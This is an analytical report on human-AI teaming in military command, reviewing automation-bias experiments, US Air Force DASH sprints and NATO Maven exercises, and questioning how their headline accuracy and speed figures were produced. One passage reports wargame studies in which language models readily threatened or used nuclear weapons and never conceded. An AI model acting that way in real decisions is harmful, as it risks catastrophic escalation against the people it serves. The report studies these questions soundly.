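Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, and every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which puts studies with different scoring on one scale. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

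In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (an effect size of 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (an effect size of 0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the software. This fits the earlier calculation of a human-AI team's error rate, in which checking helped less as the aid improved.

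The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does when approving or rejecting a target nomination. When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better by an average of 0.19, though the uncertainty includes zero. This suggests that an officer and software together are more likely to improve on either alone when the software helps draft an order than when it recommends a yes or a no.

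Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Each effect size in the table is one measured comparison.

| | 2024 review, mostly older AI | 2026 review, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes against people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes that also cover the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
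| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| When the AI explained its advice | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |
| When people and AI did different sub-tasks | No significant difference | Better results on both comparisons |

For the 2026 review, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied very widely between studies in both reviews, so neither average predicts what will happen with a particular aid.

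The averages may also cover very different kinds of team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and doubt that findings transfer freely between them. Their examples include a person and a facial-recognition system controlling entry to a building, and two people and an AI flying a reconnaissance mission. Of these two, only the reconnaissance team looks much like a headquarters.

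### Explanations, displayed confidence and time pressure

The 2024 review found no significant benefit from explanations, though designers often hope they will make an aid safer. The 2026 review associates explanations with larger gains, but only when the comparison is with people working alone. If the AI is better than the person, any feature that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores, even if they also accept more of its errors. So the 2026 result doesn't show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* raises the concern that a fluent explanation may make advice seem more credible even when the reasoning is weak.

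Showing the AI's confidence in each answer made no significant difference in the 2024 review either. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends that interfaces give reasons for low confidence, so that people know when to check more carefully. This is sensible, but it works only if the software's confidence is lower when its answer is wrong.

Evidence on time pressure is limited given its importance in war. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds both changed the time limit and hid features more heavily, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the time limit.

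Fatigue is a related problem for staff who work through the night. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants looked for undersea threats with and without software that cued possible targets. The cueing did not improve detection or classification at times of day when participants were alert. With the cueing, detection did not get worse as they tired, and their use of it stayed reasonably well calibrated. But tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. On a headquarters night shift, detection figures might look normal while the watch officer passes on a false alarm more confidently, giving the next cell less reason to question it.

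The best model for seeding errors in an exercise comes from emergency medicine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a simulated aid for time-critical cases. Each participant worked through twelve short cases: three with no AI, three with an AI that only summarised information, and six with an AI that also made recommendations. Nine recommendations were right and three were wrong. The experimenters planted the wrong ones where the right treatment was a close call, so that they would look like natural mistakes. They told participants that the system could sometimes err, but not how often. Exercise controllers could copy nearly all of this, including the comparison between an aid that only organises information and one that also recommends what to do.

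### Why people accept bad advice and reject good advice

People often start to over-rely on an aid to save effort. Checking a recommendation takes time, and it seems less worthwhile after a long run of correct ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more over-reliance errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. People who doubt their own ability also rely on advice more. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

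Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, when people fail to act because the software raised no alert. The aircraft experiments could not measure this because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer. In the river example, an omission would occur if the aid missed the vehicles by the bridge and so nobody looked at the film.

Under-reliance has other causes. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming* reports that people are less likely to rely on AI when the stakes are high, that their trust can drop sharply after they see it make a mistake, and that unclear accountability can make them more reluctant to delegate. People may also stick to their first answer. Under-reliance can also cause deaths, as in the example Kahn and colleagues give of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew had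 rejected the combat system's correct identification of the airliner as civilian.

### Does experience cure it?

Many writers on command treat education as the main remedy for automation bias. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) want military academies to cultivate the judgement it erodes, with written records of commanders' reasoning and regular practice in challenging the software.

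The experiments partly support this. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* compares students with qualified radiographers, who take and read medical images. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among the students and 4.3% among the radiographers. Experience roughly halved the harm in both studies but did not eliminate it.

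Expertise may also have a drawback. The radiographers trusted the AI less than the students did, which may have made them stick to their first decision, and the cadets were no better than the civilians at using correct advice. If a modest background in AI goes with the most switching, as Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests, a two-hour introduction could move a complete beginner in the wrong direction, toward more switching.

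The radiographers' experience is in reading images, while the cadets' comes from lessons about AI. Skill at the task seems more promising, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations do best when people are better than the AI. But none of these comparisons randomly assigned people to training, so the groups may have differed from the start. A staff college could run a better test by training a random half of a class on seeded errors and then giving both halves the same faulty aid.

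### Experts and language models in a wargame

Planning rarely has a right answer, so researchers can't count errors as they do with aircraft. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) instead compared the choices made by people and language models. They had 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, play through a simulated US-China crisis near Taiwan, and had three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) simulate teams in the same game. People and models played separately, so the experiment doesn't measure how people rely on a model's advice.

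Each team could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The two later models were more likely than the experts to use a new AI-enabled weapon for automated targeting. The simulated discussions were poor, and the players rarely disagreed. It made no significant difference whether the instructions described all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

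Lamparth and colleagues varied what they told the human teams about the AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a detectable effect on the experts' choices. The cadets, by contrast, had responded to a line about testing. With only 48 teams, the wargame could have missed a modest effect. But it is the closest of these experiments to a headquarters, with experienced people arguing in groups over an unclear situation, and there was no sign that they adjusted to the system's reliability.

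Newer models have since replaced those three, and they behave differently, but the results are still not reassuring. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models such as GPT-5.2 readily threatened nuclear action, used tactical weapons less often and rarely reached all-out nuclear war. They never made even a symbolic concession when losing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on many variations of 151 scenarios, running each variation five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Only 43% of the escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs.

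The figures don't show whether the models are more aggressive than officers would be, but the models' inconsistency may matter more to a staff. An officer who asks once for a recommended course of action can't tell that a second request might have produced a different one. Asking five times would reveal the inconsistency and would take little effort.

### What to expect in an exercise

A staff with an AI aid will probably do better than a staff without one, so comparing the two is a weak test of whether people are using the aid well. Exercise organisers should also record what the aid would have decided on its own. They have few good laboratory examples to follow, since fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes in the 2026 review included the AI alone.

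Human checking should work best on tasks the staff could do unaided. An experienced image analyst may well catch a bus labelled as an armoured carrier but is less likely to catch a bad fuel forecast, so an officer's signature on that forecast gives less assurance that it is right.

The timing of errors will also matter. If a visible mistake on Monday lowers trust for the rest of the week, a staff may seem appropriately sceptical on Thursday while rejecting a lot of good advice. Controllers can guard against this by giving different cells their first seeded error at different times.

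Based on these experiments, a staff given 30 seeded errors would accept roughly two or three at the cadets' rate and five or six at the civilians' rate. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Reliably telling the two rates apart would take about 180 independent seeded errors in each group, so evaluators will have to pool several exercises.

Staff officers can fairly object that students and online volunteers differ from them. Officers know their work, answer for their decisions and can ask a colleague, which should make them harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid- to late-career officers.

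But the laboratory may also have made people look more careful than a staff would be. Participants in the aircraft task committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas in a headquarters the aid's output often comes first. The advice was wrong about half the time, which gave participants far more reason for doubt than an aid that is right 97 times in 100. In the easier rounds, everything they needed to check the advice was on the screen, while a targeting officer may have to phone another cell and wait for a reply. Officers also follow standing instructions, and if these favour the machine's answer, as organisational practice did before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an individual's laboratory score predicts very little about how they will use the aid.

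## Battle-lab experiments with allied crews

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of two-week battle-lab experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They make the same basic comparison as the laboratory studies, people with an AI aid against people without one, but with working military crews. Canadian and British operators took part in some of the experiments. The 97% accuracy figure in the earlier error calculations comes from one of them and needs a good deal of qualification.

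### How a sprint works

The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) Cross-Functional Team, which works on the Air Force's contribution to CJADC2, leads the series. The host is the 805th Combat Training Squadron, also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, which has an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. Most of the operators are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets from a control centre.

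Each sprint deals with a small part of a crew's job. An Air Force model breaks command and control into 52 separate choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, whose reporter watched part of the second sprint. Developers from several companies and the Air Force watch a crew make one of these choices unaided, then write software to help with it. Crews try the software in 45-minute simulations while developers sit beside them, take corrections and change the code. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collects data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork.

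The squadron analyses the results and passes them to the ABMS team, which hopes to turn them into requirements for software the Air Force could buy. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron in 2025, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that he wanted to prove the process was better, not that one vendor was better than another.

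Building a tool during an experiment is quick, but it makes the tool's effect harder to measure. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how crews in the first sprint worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. Changing the scenario stopped them from reusing their answers. But they had more practice by the second run, and the second scenario may have been easier. Organisers can't have half the crews start with the software, because it doesn't exist yet. They could add another unaided run on the last day to show how much the crews had sped up without the software.

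An older Army experiment avoided the problem by using separate staffs. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels at Fort Leavenworth who did the same brigade planning tasks, one team by hand and the other with software. Because only one team used each method, any difference could have come from the officers.

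### Five sprints between April 2025 and July 2026

| Event | Crews | What the software helped to decide | Main published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | US and Canadian | Which actions are possible and permissible | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | US | Which weapon suits a target | Recommendations 16 times faster, 30 times as many solutions, over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems |
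| DASH 3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British | A whole course of action | Under 1 minute against about 19; 97% valid for the best tool against 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | US, with four allied nations observing | All three of the above, in sequence | One captain's estimate |
| DASH sprint, July 2026 | US | Not specified | None |

**DASH 1** brought together four companies, an Air Force coding team, and US and Canadian battle managers. Their software proposed actions such as striking, rescuing or resupplying whatever appeared in the scenario. The Air Force's initial analysis found that the human-AI team's average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human error. The time saving describes people and software working together, but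 the other results describe only the software's output.

Later reports often attribute three figures from DASH 2 to the whole DASH series. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the ABMS team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions, and that two vendors each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) presents these figures alongside DASH 3's results as findings of the 2025 experiments. Reports also disagree on the dates. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* puts DASH 2 in September and DASH 3 in December, but an official photograph shows DASH 2 on 29 July, and DASH 3 was already running in September.

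The DASH 2 figures are hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS team, gave a different comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025): the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. The software was therefore 120 times faster and produced about three times as many plans. At the pace Claude described, people would have written about 11 plans in an hour, so 6,000 would be more than 500 times as many, not 30 times. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about ten minutes. The figures may come from different tasks or runs, but the Air Force has not published the definitions that would settle this.

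It is also unclear how useful 6,000 solutions are. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people, and one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90% in one case. That improvement is a projection, since the Air Force has not reported a rerun with the change. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, or about 90 for each problem. The software ranked its solutions, so a crew could look only at the top few. Its usefulness would then depend on how often those were valid, which the Air Force has not released.

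Claude described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a target under cloud. To catch that, someone has to know about sensors and check the forecast, which takes time. If an officer spends one minute on each of Claude's ten plans, the job takes just over ten minutes instead of 16. That is a useful saving, but far less than a 120-fold one.

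### The two events of 2026

The experiment reported in June 2026 and the sprint reported in September were separate two-week events, though both included Space Force personnel and used the same integrating software. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) dates the photographs from MASH, the "Multi-Decision" version of the sprint, to 13 May. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* dates a photograph from the later sprint to 22 July.

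MASH linked the decisions from the first three sprints. Each simulation used three programs from different teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. One program proposed actions against a target, another ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting aircraft, sensors and timings. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built an "orchestrator", government-owned software that passes data between the programs, so the Air Force can replace one vendor's program without rebuilding the rest. Operators saw the same screens whichever vendor's program was running, so experimenters could compare the tools without an attractive display making one look better than another.

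But a chain of programs can also pass errors along. If each of the three programs were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected their mistakes, about 91% of the final plans would be free of error. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) describes generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. At the same accuracy and without corrections, a chain of 13 steps would produce error-free plans about 67% of the time. Real chains could do better if a later program or an operator catches a mistake, or worse if the programs misread each other's output. Interchangeable programs also multiply the testing, since two options for each of three functions make eight possible chains.

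The only performance figure from MASH is a captain's recollection. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could do five or six in that time with the software. During that week, the crews practised and the developers, who sat directly behind them, changed the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but early trends resembled those of the previous sprints.

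The July sprint had a crew led by a Space Force officer. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during play. New assessment software showed vendors and operators how each run had gone, with and without the vendor's tools, so they could respond immediately. This speeds up development, but developers who see the score after every run may improve the score more than the plans. Testers can guard against that by keeping some scenarios and measures hidden until the last day.

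The laboratory's lead scientist for the sprint said the data confirmed that air and space operators face the same basic mental challenges. The 711th's workload measurements could be valuable because software that saves planning time might still tire a crew by giving them more to check. The Air Force has published the conclusion without the measurements, and one sprint with a crew from both services is weak evidence for such a general claim.

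Allied participation has been uneven. Canadians took part in DASH 1, and both Canadians and Britons took part in DASH 3. At MASH, four unnamed allied nations only observed. The Air Force's account of the July sprint mentions no allies.

### 97% against 48%

DASH 3 produced the most striking published result of the sprints. Six companies and an Air Force team wrote software to produce complete courses of action, and crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on the same kinds of problem. These ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the allied operators rotated through the same positions as the Americans, and that the group mixed junior and senior people.

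The Air Force reported in a release distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service, that the software took under one minute and people took around 19 minutes. It also reported that 97% of the plans from the "best in machine-class" solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

The 97% is the score of one company's tool, Ohlund told Breaking Defense. The Air Force has not released scores for the other tools, so the comparison is between the best software and people in general. The best of several scores tends to overstate how good the tool is. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, with a 90% chance of getting any given plan right, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one would score 97% or better. The best human crew might also have scored well above 48%.

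The Air Force also hasn't said how many plans the judges scored. If the percentages are simple shares of plans, the judges scored at least 29 plans from the tool and at least 21 from people, because smaller numbers can't produce shares that round to 97% and 48%. With those minimum numbers, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 82% to nearly 100% for the tool and from about 26% to 70% for people. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the gap if every plan were an independent trial. But a tool can write many plans for one problem, and if most of its plans answered one or two problems that suited it, the 97% would be weak evidence of how well it would do on the next problem.

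Even if the gap is real, the test conditions could explain much of it. Ohlund acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, given them problems spanning several domains, and put them under time pressure for an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and people forgot or misremembered some of it. The winning company, meanwhile, had cleaned all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

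So the result supports the fairly specific claim that software with carefully prepared data can beat people who must absorb unfamiliar material in a hurry. This matters because war produces unfamiliar problems quickly. But prepared data may not be available in war, and crews would probably do better on problems they had trained for. Two further runs would separate these effects. One would give crews the same problems with a well-organised reference guide. The other would give the software the original documents without the company's preparation.

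The figures compare software alone with people alone. The Air Force has published no score for plans that people wrote or corrected with the software's help. One US operator called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests crews expected to do more work on them. Whether that work improved the plans is unknown. People who got fewer than half of their own plans right on these problems might struggle to spot the few bad ones in a set that is 97% good, although recognising a bad plan is often easier than writing a good one. The release reports that operators' trust rose during the sprint, but it gives no measure of whether they relied on the right plans.

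The published speeds are also inconsistent. Ohlund described the software as "up to 90% faster", but going from 19 minutes to under one saves about 95% of the time, while a 90% saving would leave nearly two minutes. If "90% faster" means working at 1.9 times the speed, the software would have needed ten minutes. "Up to" should describe the best case, so averaging in slower tools can't explain the mismatch. The 90% may include time that operators spent with the output, but that is a guess. None of the figures appears to count the hours that the company spent preparing its data.

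### Who judged the plans?

Someone had to judge which plans were viable, because viability is not a matter of fact like whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. The Air Force has not identified the judges, defined "viable" and "tactically valid", or said whether the judges knew where each plan came from.

Knowing whether software or a crew wrote a plan could bias a judge either way. An officer who distrusts software may search its plans for faults, and an organiser who has spent a year on the project may overlook them. Even without labels, judges might recognise the source from the format. Software fills in every fuel figure and timing, while a crew with ten minutes left writes in shorthand and expects colleagues to understand it. A judge who marks down the shorthand is partly scoring the plan's presentation.

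The subtitle of the Army research on planning aids mentions "Turing-test-like" validation, after Alan Turing's proposal that a judge should try to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone. Organisers could apply the idea to a sprint with little effort. A clerk would copy all plans into one template, remove the names and shuffle them. Two experienced officers from outside the project would score each plan separately, and the report would state how often they agreed. If they agreed on only 80% of the plans, a score of 97% would be much less reliable than it looks.

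The organisations that currently analyse the sprints are also involved in them. The squadron hosts the events and processes the results, the ABMS team sponsors the work, and the laboratory that studies the operators also built the orchestrator. They know the subject better than outsiders, but they have reason to want the programme to succeed. No technical report or peer-reviewed analysis of the series appears to be public, so outsiders have little beyond press releases and interviews.

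### "No hallucinations" and the weather

Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations during DASH 3. This claim makes sense only if "hallucinations" has its usual meaning of facts that a language model invents. DVIDS published a broader definition, incorrect or irrelevant outputs, and under that definition the claim conflicts with the scores, because even the best tool produced some invalid plans.

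Even then, its weight depends on the number of independent problems. If DASH 3 had about 20, as DASH 2 did, a clean record would be compatible with a tool that hallucinates on up to 14% of problems, by the rare-failure formula given earlier. Pooling seven tools over 20 problems would lower the bound to about 2%, but only as an average across the tools and only if their failures were independent. The failures probably weren't independent, because the tools worked from the same documents.

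The word "observed" also limits the claim. Organisers monitored the outputs, but if the tools wrote anything like DASH 2's 6,000 solutions an hour, nobody could have read them all. Seeding the outputs with errors, such as a few invented missile ranges, would have shown how many the monitors caught. Ohlund himself remains cautious about language models that lack training in military jargon and acronyms. Collins takes the claim further than Ohlund did and applies it to the experiments in general.

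In DASH 2, the software proposed an infrared weapon under cloud. Finney told SIGNAL Media that including weather was a key focus of DASH 3, but Ohlund said in the official release that it was not a primary focus. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so controllers white carded effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. Such a card doesn't test whether the software accounts for cloud blocking a weapon's sensor, unless someone enters the cloud into the data that the software reads. DASH 3's high score is therefore not evidence that the developers had fixed the earlier error.

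### Capstone 2025

In November 2025 the same squadron held a larger experiment, one of its twice-yearly capstones, at Nellis Air Force Base. The squadron uses DASH to explore future software and the capstones to try out tools that are closer to service. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* reports that members of the US Army, Navy and Marine Corps joined the Air Force, along with participants from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

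The participants worked through one scenario with two sets of missions. In one, they used Palantir software to replan air missions as circumstances changed. In the other, the one that included the allies, they used Maven Smart System and related programs to find and strike targets that appeared during play. The organisers added more capable threats, bad weather, shortages of aircraft and weapons, and closed air bases.

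Capstone was more realistic than DASH in several ways, but the Air Force released no comparison of speed or accuracy from it. Its clearest findings concern data. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force formatted their information differently, and the team had to align it inside Maven. The team also got Maven to receive J-series messages, a standard format that tactical units use to exchange tracks and orders. These results are modest but more convincing than the headline figures from DASH, because checking whether a message arrived in usable form doesn't require a panel of judges or 3,000 trials.

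Finney also singled out the use of allied officers as subject-matter experts and called for more of them. Their advice could improve software that recommends weapons across a coalition, since an Australian officer will know things about Australian ships that an American developer does not. But the allied officers would then be both advising on the tool and using it, so their performance with it is a poor guide to how well a newly arrived allied staff would use it.

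### The case for quick, unclassified sprints

In an unclassified office, companies can start writing code within days, and allies can work at the same screens. Getting new software approved for a classified network can take months, by which time the developers may have moved on to another version. Finney describes the low security barrier as intentional, to allow broad participation by allies and coalition partners. Companies also keep the rights to their code, and the Air Force learns what to ask for before it signs a large contract.

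Small tasks also make mistakes easier to see. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that with narrow uses, people still have a fairly good sense of what the answer should look like. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people contribute most when they are good at the task themselves. DASH 3 somewhat weakened this advantage by giving crews problems they had not trained for.

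The sprints look worthwhile as a way to find faults and write requirements. The cloud error surfaced within two weeks and harmed nobody. Ohlund said after DASH 3 that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and Claude attributed the errors in DASH 2 partly to the short time for coding, which left no room for the checks a fielded system would need. If people quote a number from such an event without those warnings, readers may mistake it for a measure of reliability.

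To keep the events unclassified, the organisers replaced real networks and weapons data with approximations, which made the events considerably less realistic. Battle managers worked without the displays and performance figures they knew, which may have lowered their scores, and the software was not exposed to the gaps and delays of a working network. Nobody had to decide which data a British or Canadian officer could see, because everyone could see all of it.

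The Air Force now plans to move successful tools onto classified networks. The software will then run on different data, so its accuracy will have to be measured again. Allies could walk into the office in Las Vegas, but they will need permission to see results from the classified networks.

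## NATO command-post exercises

NATO tries out its own Maven system, NATO MSS, in command-post exercises that last a week or more and involve thousands of staff officers. These exercises are much closer to how an alliance would use a decision aid in a crisis than the Las Vegas sprints, in which a few crews had 45 minutes to solve small problems. However, NATO has published even less than the US Air Force about how well the software performed.

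### How an exercise runs

Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), the headquarters of NATO's operational command, schedules the STEADFAST exercises. The Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, designs and directs them. NATO wants the aims of its exercises to reflect current operational requirements, so planners use the alliance's defence plans to work out what each headquarters needs to practise. STEADFAST DUEL 2025 took almost two years to prepare, according to the official account, Kucukaksoy and Lester's *STEADFAST DUEL 2025* (2025). The Centre also supplied the setting in which the crisis unfolds. Shortly before the exercise, the Centre's specialists held two wargames at Joint Force Command Brunssum in the Netherlands, as the Centre reports in *The JWC Wargaming Branch Conducts Two Wargames* (2025).

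Planners then write the script, the main events list/main incidents list (MEL/MIL), which consists of storylines, the events within them, and the injects that bring those events to the players. In a hypothetical storyline, saboteurs attack a port that allied reinforcements need, and one event is a fire at the fuel depot. Its injects might be a call from the port authority to the logistics cell at 03:00, a satellite image for the intelligence cell an hour later, and a rumour on social media that allied troops started the fire. A useful script also records who sends each inject and how the planners expect the headquarters to respond.

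The players are the headquarters being trained, which NATO calls "training audiences". STEADFAST DUEL 2025 had 16 of them, with Brunssum as the main one, and more than 7,000 people at sites in Europe and the United States. It was the first STEADFAST exercise to run round the clock, so it offered a chance to look for the overconfidence that tired operators showed in the laboratory.

The control staff feed the players' orders into the simulation, decide how the enemy responds, and release, delay or rewrite injects. During unscripted periods of "dynamic play", controllers invent events in response to what the players do. An Army planner quoted in DVIDS's *Precision in Planning* said the control group for Avenger Triad 25, a linked US-led exercise, had about 2,500 people to simulate 620,000 soldiers.

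Evaluators and observers record how the headquarters performed. They often come from the same small pool of specialists as the players. At STEADFAST DUEL 2025, staff from NATO's centre of excellence for space played the enemy in space while a colleague sat on the evaluation team, according to NATO Space COE's *Steadfast Duel 2025*. Few people know enough about military space operations to do either job. The evaluation covers headquarters and plans, so the decision aid is not assessed in its own right unless someone organises a separate assessment.

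### NATO MSS from 2025 to 2026

Staff first used the NATO Maven Smart System in an exercise in May 2025. That August, the Joint Warfare Centre trained more than 100 people on it. Colonel Arnel David of Task Force Maven said the upcoming STEADFAST DUEL would be the operational command's first real test of the technology, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

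NATO does not appear to have published the results of that test. Kucukaksoy and Lester, who work for NATO commands in public affairs and as a staff writer, respectively, describe an experiment with a command system that used large language models. The system may have been MSS, but they never mention MSS by name. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops future capabilities, ran the experiment to see how new technology could speed up decisions and improve awareness. They report no measurements of decision speed or awareness.

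STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 ended on 13 May 2026 after nine days, with about 8,000 participants. By then, every headquarters in the operational command and nearly 550 staff at the Joint Warfare Centre were using MSS, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2026). The user count does not show how much of their work staff did on the system, since an officer who opens MSS each morning and then briefs from slides would still count as a user. David told Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that senior leaders supported the new tools but many of his peers preferred to stick with PowerPoint.

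SHAPE said the exercise "stress-tested" NATO's military plans, as quoted in Ukrinform's *NATO concludes Steadfast Deterrence 2026 exercise in Europe* (2026). That might mean confronting the plans with a stronger enemy or a second crisis. Stress-testing a decision aid means deliberately degrading its data, its communications, the time available or the aid itself, which SHAPE did not claim to have done.

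NATO's Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), NATO's communications agency confirmed this four days later in a letter to SHAPE, stating that the system met all of the operational command's requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately granted the system full accreditation for the alliance's classified network. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports the milestone without the word "technical", while Forces News still used the term "initial operating capability" in November.

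Neither decision shows how often the aid is right. Security accreditation concerns whether a system protects its information, and a secure system can still recommend the wrong target. The capability decision could be better evidence if the requirements included accuracy and the testers measured it, but NATO has released neither the requirements nor the test results. The platform supports different AI models, including ones from Mistral and Meta, and NATO plans to add more, so an evaluator would have to record which model a staff was using.

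STEADFAST DUEL 2026, held from 6 to 15 October, again involved all 32 allies and about 8,000 people. MSS helped headquarters exchange information and build a common operating picture, according to Libertad Digital's *La OTAN pone a prueba sus planes de defensa en el este* (2026). An experiment team from Allied Command Transformation studied new concepts, decision-making and escalation. NATO's air command is revising its command arrangements using lessons from the 2025 exercise. As with the earlier exercises, NATO did not publish how complete or accurate the common operating picture was.

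### Corps exercises and the French alternative

US Army headquarters in Europe use Maven in their own exercises. V Corps used it in Warfighter 26-03 in early 2026, alongside Germany's 10th Panzer Division and a Polish mechanised brigade. Blanco (2026), writing for the corps in *The Brain of the Battlefield*, calls the results "immediate and tangible" and says decisions came much faster, but gives no times. He describes Maven as a digital spotter that can flag vehicles in thousands of hours of video. The exercise was probably a weak test of that function, because simulated vehicles do not appear in real drone footage. Unless organisers produce artificial images, the software receives reports of vehicles that the simulation has already identified.

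In Blanco's account, Major Jeffrey Wilson, the corps' operations research officer, said that AI tools need defined inputs, instructions and supporting data that match how the unit works, and that without them the outputs may be inconsistent or impossible to act on. A corps that has spent months preparing its data could therefore get good results from an aid that would not work for a newly arrived allied division.

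Avenger Triad 26 ran alongside STEADFAST DUEL in October 2026. The two exercises had first shared a scenario and command systems in 2025. Avenger Triad 26 involved 4,000 people, including staff from American, Polish, French and German-Netherlands corps headquarters. According to Eurasia Review's *Exercise Avenger Triad 26 Enhances Security Along NATO's Eastern Flank* (2026), the simulation contained more than 2.2 million friendly and enemy forces. The Army said the two exercises sped up decisions, but did not attribute this to AI or report how much time they saved.

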